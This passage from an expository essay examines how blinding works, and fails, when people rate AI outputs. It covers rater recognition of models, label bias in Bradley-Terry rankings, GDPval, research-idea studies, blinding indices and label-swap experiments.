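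### From identifiable answers to biased votes

None of these studies tested whether voters can recognise models. Software can compare thousands of word frequencies, while most people wouldn't notice whether a dash has spaces around it, so people's ability to recognise authors has to be measured separately.

Recognising which model wrote an answer changes a vote only if the voter also has an opinion about the company and lets it affect the choice. A voter who recognises Claude's style, has no feelings about Anthropic and picks the more accurate answer has cast an unbiased vote. So has one who picks an answer for its dry wit without knowing which model is known for it.

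The more often voters recognise a model, the larger the false lead their bias can give it. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, 30% of voters recognised a model and gave it a false lead of 10 Elo points. If voters could recognise it 95% of the time, as the best classifiers can, the same label bonus would produce a false lead of about 33 points. At 5%, the lead would be less than 2 points. If the voters who recognise the model don't care who made it, the bonus is zero and there is no false lead, even with perfect recognition.

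The accuracy of the best software is an upper limit on how much voters can learn about the author from the text, but it doesn't measure how biased their votes are. The limit rises as the software improves, and it doesn't account for clues outside the text, such as an answer's speed or a file name that reveals the model.

An assisting model could come much closer to this limit than a human rater, because it is software too. If it reviews two answers for a rater and wrote one of them, hiding the names on the screen may not stop it from recognising its own work. In the Desai experiment, only GPT-6.1 Sol was better at spotting its own lab's texts than those of the other big labs. Recognising its own work doesn't in itself make a model's review unfair, so self-preference in AI judges needs to be tested separately.

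Low accuracy is easier to interpret than high accuracy. When Sun and colleagues compared two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion parameters), their classifier was right only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If a classifier trained on thousands of examples does that badly, a person reading a single pair of answers has very little chance of telling which model wrote which. A developer could run this check before hiring raters.

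## GDPval and a study of research ideas: two ways to blind expert graders

Expert graders spend longer on a text than visitors to a voting site, so they have more chance to notice how it is written. Removing the model's name may not be enough to blind them. In one large study, OpenAI removed the names and left the writing unchanged. In another, researchers at Stanford had a language model rewrite every text in the same style.

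### Grading professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The finished work includes slide decks, spreadsheets and design files, and the average task takes a professional seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, graders compared the models' work with that of another professional in their own occupation. A grader read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each of seven models attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

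Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, did best on GDPval, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. Favouritism towards OpenAI, which ran the study, can't explain that result. But graders were comparing a model's work with a person's, so their feelings about AI in general could matter more than their feelings about any one company.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that the blinding worked. Agreement would go up if every grader spotted the AI's work and marked it down.

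### Clean file names, recognisable writing

The researchers removed model names from the file names. They didn't change the style or content, because they wanted people to grade what the models had produced. In a footnote, they acknowledge that experts may still have recognized where the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

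It would have been easy to delete a model's name from its answer, or to drop the comparison as Chatbot Arena does. There is an argument for leaving the name in, since a client might reasonably complain about a report signed by a chatbot. The em dashes and the first person are harder to remove without rewriting the text.

The models' mistakes were also clues that a machine had done the work. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers changed its instructions, and responses from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised file. A grader who finds a file missing has good reason to suspect a machine, but would have equally good reason to mark down a person's work for the same mistake.

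Suppose graders recognised the AI's work in 60% of comparisons, and that recognising it made them 5 percentage points less likely to rate it at least as good as the person's. The overall figure would then be 3 points too low. With perfect blinding, Claude's 47.6% would have been 50.6%, just over half instead of just under. These inputs are invented, and the real ones, which could be larger or smaller, can't be worked out from the win rates alone.

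### Rewriting every proposal in one style

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to compare ideas, not prose. They paid 49 researchers $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models, across seven topics. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it generated 4,000 rough ideas, discarded the roughly 95% that were near-duplicates, and ranked the rest.

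The people and the agent filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, the method, the experiments and a fallback plan. A language model then edited the proposals to match the template's style. It could change wording, punctuation and layout, and had to replace informal phrases. It also had to keep every example and detail, and could not rename any method or dataset, except to update mentions of Claude or Llama to the latest version. This update probably helped the blinding, because an AI trained on older text may suggest outdated models. One of the researchers then checked each human proposal by hand to make sure the rewriting had not lost anything.

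To test the result, Si and colleagues asked experts to say which proposals came from AI. The experts were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is encouraging, but the researchers call the check small-scale, and small checks are imprecise. With 20 judgments, for example, a score of 50% would fit a true accuracy from about 30% to 70%.

Some clues to authorship probably survived the rewriting. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI's 1,186, and an editor that must keep every detail can't do much to even out the lengths. If the lengths follow a bell curve, someone who labelled every proposal over 1,044 words as AI and the rest as human would be right about 72% of the time. A reviewer who sees only three or four proposals is unlikely to work out the cutoff, though one who reads dozens might. The names of methods survived as well. One AI proposal had a step called "Constellation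 Formation", and a reviewer who knew that AI often produces grand names could have suspected that AI wrote it.

In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without being told who had written what. They scored the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. When a researcher picked the best AI ideas by hand, the score rose to 5.81. The AI's advantage in novelty held up in three statistical tests. Its ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could be due to chance.

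The rewriting makes it much less likely that reviewers were responding to polished AI prose. The comparison still wasn't entirely fair, because 37 of the 49 people thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

The reviewers were judging plans, which can sound better than they turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24, and the researchers didn't know where their own idea came from. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the papers blind.

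The table shows the average scores for these 43 ideas before and after someone carried them out.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up slightly behind, although with only 43 projects the final gap isn't statistically significant. Their scores fell further than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and that difference is statistically significant on each.

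The first group of reviewers had therefore overrated the AI's ideas without knowing whose they were. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring a source, but it doesn't help them predict which experiments will fail.

The writing style was also more uniform in the follow-up than in the original study, because human researchers wrote all the papers. If traces of AI prose had appealed to the first reviewers, most of those traces would have been gone from the follow-up papers. Their absence could explain part of the fall in scores, but the second group of reviewers also saw experimental results, and the study can't separate the two effects.

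### What rewriting takes away

Rewriting suited Si and colleagues because they regarded style as a distraction, but in GDPval style was part of the job. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. Putting every deliverable into the same plain layout would have hidden one of the main clues to Claude's identity, but it would also have removed much of what graders liked about Claude's work. GPT-5 might then have come first, which would have misled a client who cares about slides.

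The same problem arises with ordinary chatbot answers. A clear explanation with a well-chosen example is better than a muddled one with the same facts. If an editor rewrites both in the same competent prose, the muddled answer improves and the clear one may get worse, so the difference in quality shrinks.

The rewriting model can also correct a mistake or introduce a new one. Si and colleagues could check for such changes by hand because they had only 49 human proposals, but GDPval had 4,620 deliverables, from seven models making three attempts at each of 220 tasks. Many of these were files that a language model can't simply paraphrase.

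It takes less effort to restrict the format before anyone produces the work. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) gave cardiologists heart scans already marked with a first measurement, made by either an AI or a sonographer, the technician who performs such scans. The AI could have marked every heartbeat in the video, which would have identified it immediately, so the researchers had it mark just one, as the sonographers did. This left the AI's measurement intact, but it meant the trial didn't test whether marking every beat would have been more useful.

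Researchers who aren't sure whether style matters could have one group of graders rate a sample of the original work and another group rate rewritten versions of it. If the models rank in the same order, neither recognition nor presentation explains the ranking. If the order changes, one of them does, and to tell which, the researchers need to know whether the graders recognised the source of any of the work.

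### Who can spot AI writing

People's ability to recognise AI writing varies widely. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked freelancers to label articles as written by a human or by AI. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

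Four of the freelancers rarely used AI, or didn't use it for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were barely better than chance. Five others used AI often for tasks such as editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged only about 4% of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. The weaker group was nearly as confident, rating its certainty at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the stronger group.

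The five frequent users labeled 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about one. Paraphrasing the AI articles didn't fool them. They looked for words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures, and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where AI uses "notes" or "explains".

Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught only 17% of articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers told the model to write more like a human. Five people is also a small sample, and Russell and colleagues had recruited four of them because they had similar backgrounds to an early high scorer. Still, the group's result is worrying for anyone who hires professional raters, because people who compare AI answers for a living soon become frequent readers of AI text.

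*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Its 1,054 participants rated news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and their ratings of human and AI text did not differ significantly. This evidence is much weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments came from AI, so if people saw them in proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The figures are also inconsistent, since the paper reports at least five judgments per person, which would make more than 5,000.

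The two results may still be compatible, because most people don't spend their working day editing AI text. Loth and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). They also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, so practice may help raters recognise AI until they get tired.

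How often readers recognise AI writing also depends on the model. Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, asked 21 specialists, mostly librarians, to read three data management plans, which US medical researchers submit to explain how they will store and share data. Fifteen recognised Llama 3.3's plan as AI-written, but only three recognised GPT-4.1's. Fourteen correctly identified the human plan. More than half of the specialists didn't use AI tools at work, so a group like Russell's frequent users might have done better.

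None of these three studies tested whether people could name the model. Such tests seem scarce, though naming the model is what matters on a ranking site, where every answer comes from AI. Software can often do it, but a person who notices that a text "sounds like AI" may not know which company's model wrote it. Russell's results include one hint that skill at spotting AI text is partly specific to the model. A freelancer who had never used Claude caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Three others who were new to Claude had no such trouble.

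### Bang's blinding index

Researchers who want to know whether their blinding worked can ask the raters to guess. Drug trials have done this for decades, and the statistician Heejung Bang proposed a standard way of scoring the guesses in 2004. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how it works:

index = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + unsure)

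Suppose 100 graders each read a text by an AI and guess whether a person or an AI wrote it. If 50 are right, 20 are wrong and 30 say they don't know, the index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. A score of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, −1 means everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 means equal numbers guessed right and wrong.

The score of 0.30 could mean that 30 of 100 graders recognised the AI, another 40 guessed at random and split evenly, and 30 had no opinion. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list two common cutoffs for successful blinding, a strict 0.2 and a looser 0.3, but call them ad hoc. The score just fails the looser one.

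Researchers should calculate the index separately for each source, because a single figure can be misleading. In a Chinese trial of acupuncture, almost all the patients believed they were getting the real treatment. All 42 who received it guessed correctly, for an index of 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 who received the fake treatment also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81, so the patients could hardly tell the two apart. Raters who suspect that every answer came from AI would produce the same pattern.

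The table shows the formula applied to several studies. The violin study is probably the closest of the medical tutorial's examples to rating AI answers. In it, renowned soloists played old and new instruments without knowing which was which.

| What people were guessing about | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart measurement by AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.07 |
| Heart measurement by sonographer | 573 | 418 | 764 | 0.09 |
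| New violin | 15 | 18 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Old violin | 18 | 13 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Real acupuncture | 42 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fake acupuncture | 2 | 19 | 0 | −0.81 |
| Data plan by GPT-4.1 | 3 | 18 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Data plan by Llama 3.3 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Data plan by a person | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0.33 |

By this measure the heart trial and the violin study were well blinded. The cardiologists were right slightly more often than wrong, but they were unsure about 43% of the scans.

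An "unsure" answer doesn't always mean the person has no idea. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, a study of 26 surgical patients, made those who had said "don't know" pick an answer. The index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With 13 people in each group, a couple of answers can move the index a long way, but the direction of the change isn't predictable. In the worked example, if the 30 unsure graders had to choose and 20 were right, the index would rise from 0.30 to 0.40.

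*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* raises the more basic objection that Bang's formula assumes people with no information will guess each option equally often. The acupuncture patients didn't. Comparing answers in pairs can avoid this problem. If graders know that one of two deliverables came from a person and have to say which, a general suspicion of AI doesn't help them choose. As long as the order is random, guesses will be right half the time.

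The formula can mislead when graders have to name one of several models. With seven models, random guessing is right one time in seven, which gives an index of 1/7 − 6/7 = −0.71. A grader who named the correct model 40% of the time would score 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. By the usual cutoffs, that is close to good blinding, even though the grader is nearly three times as accurate as chance. For a test like this, it is better to report the share of correct guesses next to the share expected from chance.

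### When graders guess from quality

The index can also be high when graders haven't recognised anyone's style. Suppose they know nothing about how AI writes but assume that people do better work, so in each pair they guess that the better deliverable is the human one. If the human work is better in 70% of pairs and the graders judge quality correctly, they will guess right 70% of the time and the index will be 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The researchers would conclude that the blinding had failed, even though the graders had only inferred authorship from quality.

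Drug trials have the same difficulty. In a trial of pramipexole for depressed patients who had lost the ability to feel pleasure, 60% of patients on the drug had nausea, compared with 14% of those on the placebo (Ventorp, Asp and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*). Patients on the drug also improved more. If nausea leads patients to guess that they are on the drug, the blinding has failed, and the belief could affect how they describe their mood. But others may guess correctly only because the drug works and they feel better, and a count of correct guesses includes both groups. For this reason, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for reporting medical trials, does not require researchers to test their blinding, but asks those who do to report the results in full, with their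 limitations.

The specialists who rated data management plans seem to have guessed authorship from quality. Nineteen of the 21 were satisfied with GPT-4.1's plan, and 18 thought a human wrote it. Only four were satisfied with Llama's, and 15 identified it as AI. The human plans fell between the two on both measures. The specialists rated the plans before guessing who wrote them, so many may have reasoned that a good plan must be a person's work. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may write more like a person, and the specialists may have liked its plan partly for that reason.

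If they were guessing from quality, the index of −0.71 for GPT-4.1 isn't evidence of good blinding either. The 18 wrong guesses could easily hide a specialist who did recognise its style. A wrong guess can still sway a rating, as with voters who mistake Kimi K3 for Claude.

One possible remedy is to ask for the guess before the rating. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists first guessed whether an AI or a junior colleague had prepared the material, then made their own diagnosis. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times, an overall index of about 0.02. Their own diagnosis couldn't have influenced the guess, although they could still have noticed obvious errors. But a rater who has just written down "AI" may judge the work differently. Giving the guessing task to a separate group of similar raters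 avoids this.

Asking graders to explain their guesses also helps show whether they relied on style ("it uses 'testament' twice") or quality ("the figures are wrong"). Russell and colleagues had their freelancers highlight the passages behind each guess and explain it in a paragraph. People don't always know why they made a guess, so their reasons are only a rough guide.

He and colleagues also grouped their results by what the cardiologists had guessed about the source. The cardiologists changed the AI's measurements less than the sonographers' whether they thought the source was AI, thought it was a sonographer or weren't sure, though when they thought it was AI the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a preference for AI didn't produce the result. But the cardiologists also made the smallest changes when they were unsure of the source, perhaps because a measurement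 that needed no correction gave them no clue to where it came from. If so, grouping the scans by guess also partly groups them by the quality of the measurements.

A cleaner check would use only pairs of deliverables that other graders had rated as equally good, so that quality would be little help in telling them apart. If people could still pick out the AI's work much more than half the time, they would have to be using its style or some other clue, which the researchers could try to identify from the reasons people gave.

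## Telling users they have a strong or a weak model

Researchers can test whether beliefs about an answer's author change its ratings by giving people the same model and telling them different things about it.

### One model, three descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, ran such an experiment with 162 US workers from an online panel. They sorted three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic into a bottom, middle and top tier within each family. Each participant read a page with a model's name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then used one of the six models.

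The page described the wrong model to two thirds of the participants. The "oversold" group read about a better model than the one they were using, such as GPT-5 when they had GPT-3.5, and the "undersold" group read about a worse one. The remaining third read an accurate description.

Participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny meanings for acronyms, such as "Your Orientation Lacks Direction" for YOLD. The best entry in each task won $10.

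The table shows the average ratings before anyone had used the model. Cohen's d is the gap between the undersold and oversold groups divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Rating before use | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 0.43 |
| Intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 | 0.66 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen oversold participant would give the model a higher intelligence rating than a randomly chosen undersold participant would about 68% of the time, and a higher usefulness rating 62% of the time. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from people who had read that their model was weak. The oversold group's small lead over the accurate group could be due to chance.

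Participants gave these ratings before trying the model, so the ratings reflect only the description. After the three tasks, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They report how much each group's ratings changed, but not the averages after use or a test of the remaining gap, so the size of that gap is unclear.

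The paper's description of the procedure puts the first survey before the page about the model, but the rest of the paper is written as if the page came first. That description is probably a mistake. If the survey had come first, the page couldn't have caused the early gap in perceived intelligence, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand experiments.

### Prompting style and the quality of the work

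On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them. They tended to give orders, such as "try again". Undersold participants more often built on what the model had written, for instance by asking it to keep the animal theme but make it funnier. Their final acronyms were also less similar to the model's wording, scoring 0.17 compared with 0.32 for the oversold group, on a scale where 1 means identical.

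Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, but the two groups used different mixes of models. Nobody can oversell a top-tier model or undersell a bottom-tier one, so two thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model and two thirds of the undersold group had a top-tier one. People may have typed "try again" because the acronyms were bad. Comparing only the participants with a middle-tier model would remove this problem but leave just 18 people in each group.

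Another experiment gives some reason to suspect the models. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered British participants a choice between a five-star and a three-star model. Both were really GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the three-star model, which had the better energy grade. They wrote about as many prompts as the others, and of similar length, but the study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

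A random user of the "five-star" model reported higher satisfaction than a random user of the "three-star" one about 63% of the time. Participants picked their own model, so some of that gap may come from differences between people who chose the greener option and people who didn't.

In the Morabito experiment, the quality of the work depended on the real model. GPT-5 graded every submission, and each step up in model tier raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14. That increase could be chance, but descriptions may still affect quality, since the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to +0.4. This analysis included both factors at once, so it avoids the problem with the prompting comparison.

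Older experiments with fake AI had mixed results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told some participants that an AI would use their webcam image to choose suitable word puzzles. This changed how people rated the experience but not how many errors they made. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people with a fake AI did better and responded faster even after researchers told them to expect poor results. Those participants did the task themselves, whereas a chatbot writes a decent cover letter regardless of the user's opinion of it.

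### Were users really rating the pitch?

The paper's title comes from its analysis of why people changed their ratings. The quality of a participant's work didn't predict the change in ratings of usefulness (standardised coefficient −0.01) or intelligence (0.11). Whether the model had met the participant's expectations did predict it (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence), as did a gain in the participant's confidence about doing the tasks with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

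This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper analyses only the change in users' ratings. Someone who expects an excellent model, gets one, and rates it highly both times shows no change. To test whether users notice quality, it would be better to check whether quality predicts their final rating. Asking people whether a model met their expectations is also quite close to asking whether their opinion of it rose or fell.

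The grades were noisy too. On a sample of the work, GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with the average human grade, about the same as the correlation between individual human graders. Participants could have responded to differences in quality that the grades didn't reflect.

Other evidence supports the simpler claim that expectations affect ratings. Sun, Dillion and colleagues (*From Expectation to Evaluation*, 2026) ran two experiments with 1,260 participants and found that raising people's expectations led them to give better ratings to suggestions of equal quality.

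### Why the result doesn't carry over to blind votes

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, saying that the preference data behind them measures expectations at least as much as it measures the models. But each participant in their study rated one model after reading its name and scores, while Arena's voters choose between two answers without seeing which models wrote them.

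The difference matters because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two models. If expectations add eA to model A's appeal and eB to model B's, the label bias b from earlier is eA − eB. Voters who don't know the names may still expect a lot from chatbots in general, and may mark both answers as bad, but that expectation applies equally to both and cancels out.

The bias returns when voters recognise a model. We can't tell from the experiment how large the bias would then be, because no participant chose between two answers. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding model names, but write that the benefit is an open question because users may recognise a model from its output.

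Their warning fits named ratings much better, such as a thumbs-up button in an app, a customer survey, or votes in Arena's Side by Side mode. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking somewhere in between, in which people compare an answer from the model they are currently using with one from a randomly drawn opponent. Even if neither answer is named, a user who has just spent ten minutes with one of the models may recognize its style.

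### The GPT-5 and GPT-4o blind test

A public argument in August 2025 gave many users a reason to try a blind comparison. OpenAI withdrew the older GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on August 7. Users complained within hours that the new model was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option a day later.

VentureBeat reported that an anonymous developer then built a website to test whether people would still choose the model they preferred when its name was hidden. For each prompt, visitors saw two unlabeled answers and picked the one they liked better. After 5, 10 or 20 rounds, the site showed them which model they had chosen more often.

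The developer instructed both models to write short answers with no formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which". OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be less effusive and use fewer emoji, so a cheerful answer full of emoji would probably have come from GPT-4o. A campaign to save GPT-4o was under way, so anyone who recognised its answers could have voted for them out of loyalty.

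The instruction also removed some of what people missed about the old model. One Reddit user complained of getting a single sentence where the old model would have written a little paragraph with an exclamation point. Because both models wrote briefly in the test, that user couldn't vote for the longer, warmer reply. The test could measure which model people preferred when both were terse, but many of the complaints were about how the models wrote without the instruction. The test also used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, so it provides little evidence about GPT-5 on hard problems.

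The short answers probably still contained clues about which model wrote them, since software can identify models from one short paragraph. People may be much worse at this, but the website had no check on whether its users could identify the models.

A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. This proves little about users in general, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result. Suppose 1,000 people took it and half preferred each model. If 10% of those who preferred GPT-5 posted their result, perhaps because it surprised them, and 6% of those who preferred GPT-4o did, there would be 50 posts for GPT-5 and 30 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would have about 63% of the posts despite the even split.

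Individual results from the short version are also unreliable. Someone with no preference has a 37.5% chance of choosing the same model in at least four of the five rounds. Over 20 rounds, the chance of an equally lopsided result, with one model chosen 16 or more times, is only about 1%.

Surge AI, a company that sells human-rated data, ran a more organised comparison of the same two chat models. Evaluators wrote their own prompts and saw the answers as "Model A" and "Model B", with the letters reassigned for each conversation. They rated which model was better on a seven-point scale and explained their judgments on traits such as tone and emotional intelligence. Heiner reports in *Bringing light to the GPT-4o vs. GPT-5 personality controversy* that 490 evaluators held 850 conversations and slightly preferred GPT-4o.

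Surge's result is the opposite of the website's, but the two don't really conflict, because the prompts, instructions and people differed and both margins were small. Surge's result does suggest that some of the attachment to GPT-4o was a real preference for how it writes, since the evaluators didn't know which model they were talking to.

### The thin evidence on brand names

The cleanest test of a brand name's effect would show people identical answers under the model's true name, a rival's name or no name. No published experiment appears to have done this with human raters. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports such a test with AI judges. Direct evidence on how brand names affect people is therefore limited, and the closest experiments each leave out something important.

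The Morabito experiment labelled models with real model names, some correct and some incorrect. But it never gave a model a rival company's name, and every group saw a name. The names also came with scores, so a participant who had never heard of GPT-3.5 could still see that it ranked last in its family.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) included a group without brand names in the second experiment of *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. The 666 participants rated the credibility of short texts on general knowledge, half of which contained errors. The texts appeared to come from ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia, or from unbranded versions of the same three formats. The brand made no detectable difference to the ratings (p = 0.973). This is evidence that the word "ChatGPT" doesn't automatically make a text more believable,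 but it doesn't show what would happen if raters saw "ChatGPT" on one answer and "Gemini" on the other.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of a model's stated nationality instead. They told 403 Americans they would debate a new chatbot, either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their opinion on government surveillance or social media.

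Before the debate, people trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions less (d = 0.26), though they thought it just as competent. Afterwards, the two groups had changed their minds by similar amounts and rated the chatbot as about equally objective. A label can apparently make people wary without changing how they respond to what they read. Both names were invented, so neither had a reputation for good or bad answers.

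These results suggest that a statement about a model's ability affects ratings more than a bare name does. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies differed in their questions and participants. None of them provides a value for b that a ranking site could use.

### When reputation is real evidence

Some people would object that raters are right to consider a model's name, just as patients consider a doctor's qualifications because they can't check the diagnosis themselves. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people use a source's apparent expertise and goodwill to decide what to accept. The Morabito experiment gives the objection some support. Participants with higher-tier models produced better work, so an accurate label would have been informative.

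The argument is strongest when two answers conflict and the rater can't check either. Suppose model X gets 90% of questions about drug interactions right, model Y gets 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. X alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and Y alone on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When exactly one is right, a rater who knows this record can pick X every time and be right about 79% of the time. A blinded rater who finds both answers equally convincing will be right in only half of those cases.

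But if every rater does this, X gets all the votes, including those for the 21% of cases in which Y was right. The votes then reflect only what raters already believed about X. Suppose Y's maker releases an update that gets 95% of the questions right. Now X is right in only 32% of the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong, but raters who rely on its old reputation will keep choosing X.

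A model's reputation may also come from the ranking. Morabito and colleagues' introductory pages showed reasoning and creativity scores based on Arena's leaderboards. If people saw scores like these before voting, and those votes counted toward the next leaderboard, an early lead could sustain itself.

Whether to hide names is less clear-cut for training, because in the drug example raters who see the names pick the right answer more often than raters who don't. But a reward model trained on votes that always favour X can learn to reward X's style, even when X is wrong. Blind votes on answers that nobody can check are mostly noise, which wastes money but doesn't push the reward model toward one company. A developer who trusts X's record can still use it separately, for instance by giving X's answers more weight on medical questions.

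People should usually look at the model's name when deciding which answer to act on or which model to pay for. A company that wants to know whether customers will be happy with a product might also reasonably show raters the name, since its customers will see it. Names should be hidden when the ratings are supposed to measure the answers, because nobody can reliably remove the effect of a model's reputation afterwards.

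The right choice can also depend on what the eventual users will know about the model. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* describes ratings from people who talked to models without knowing who made them. For a business that uses Gemini in its customer-service chatbot, those ratings are more relevant than ratings from people who knew the maker, because its customers may never learn that Google made the model.

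But hiding the name doesn't help raters check the answer, and they may rely on another cue instead. In the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when a chatbot seemed to be typing them out than when the same words appeared as an encyclopedia entry. For questions like the one about drug interactions, it would be better to hire a pharmacist, give raters a reference answer, or let them say they can't tell.

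## Telling raters whether a person or a machine wrote the text

Few experiments have tested how an AI company's name affects ratings, but many have tested the labels "human" and "AI". The most informative of these use a label swap, in which researchers put false source labels on some texts to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

### How a label swap works

In a full label swap, three groups of readers compare the same two texts, one by a person and one by an AI. The first group sees no labels, the second sees the true labels, and the third sees the labels swapped. Researchers assign readers to groups at random, so the groups should differ only in the labels they see.

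Suppose 60% of the first group choose the AI text, compared with 50% of the second and 70% of the third. The AI text is more popular, and the labels move its share by 10 points in either direction. If readers had ignored the labels, all three figures would be close to 60%.

The third group helps distinguish between two explanations for the AI text's share falling from 60% to 50% under true labels. Readers might be biased against AI, or the labels might have made them read more closely and notice real faults in the AI text. Closer reading would lower the AI text's share whichever label it carried, whereas bias would raise its share when it was labeled as human.

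The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a calculation. Let t be the AI text's advantage in strength over the human text, and b the extra pull of the label "human" over the label "AI". The log-odds of a share p are log[p / (1 − p)], and for the AI text's share they should be:

- no labels: t
- true labels: t − b
- swapped labels: t + b

Half the difference between the last two is b, and their average is t. The result from the group without labels should also match t, so it can be used as a check.

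### Queneau against GPT-4

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used all three groups to study literary style. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people read five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched a style such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction".

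Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. True labels lowered its share to 47.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin report the 13.7-percentage-point gap between the two labelled groups as the bias. That gap combines the drop from true labels with the rise from swapped ones. True labels alone lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points, about half as much.

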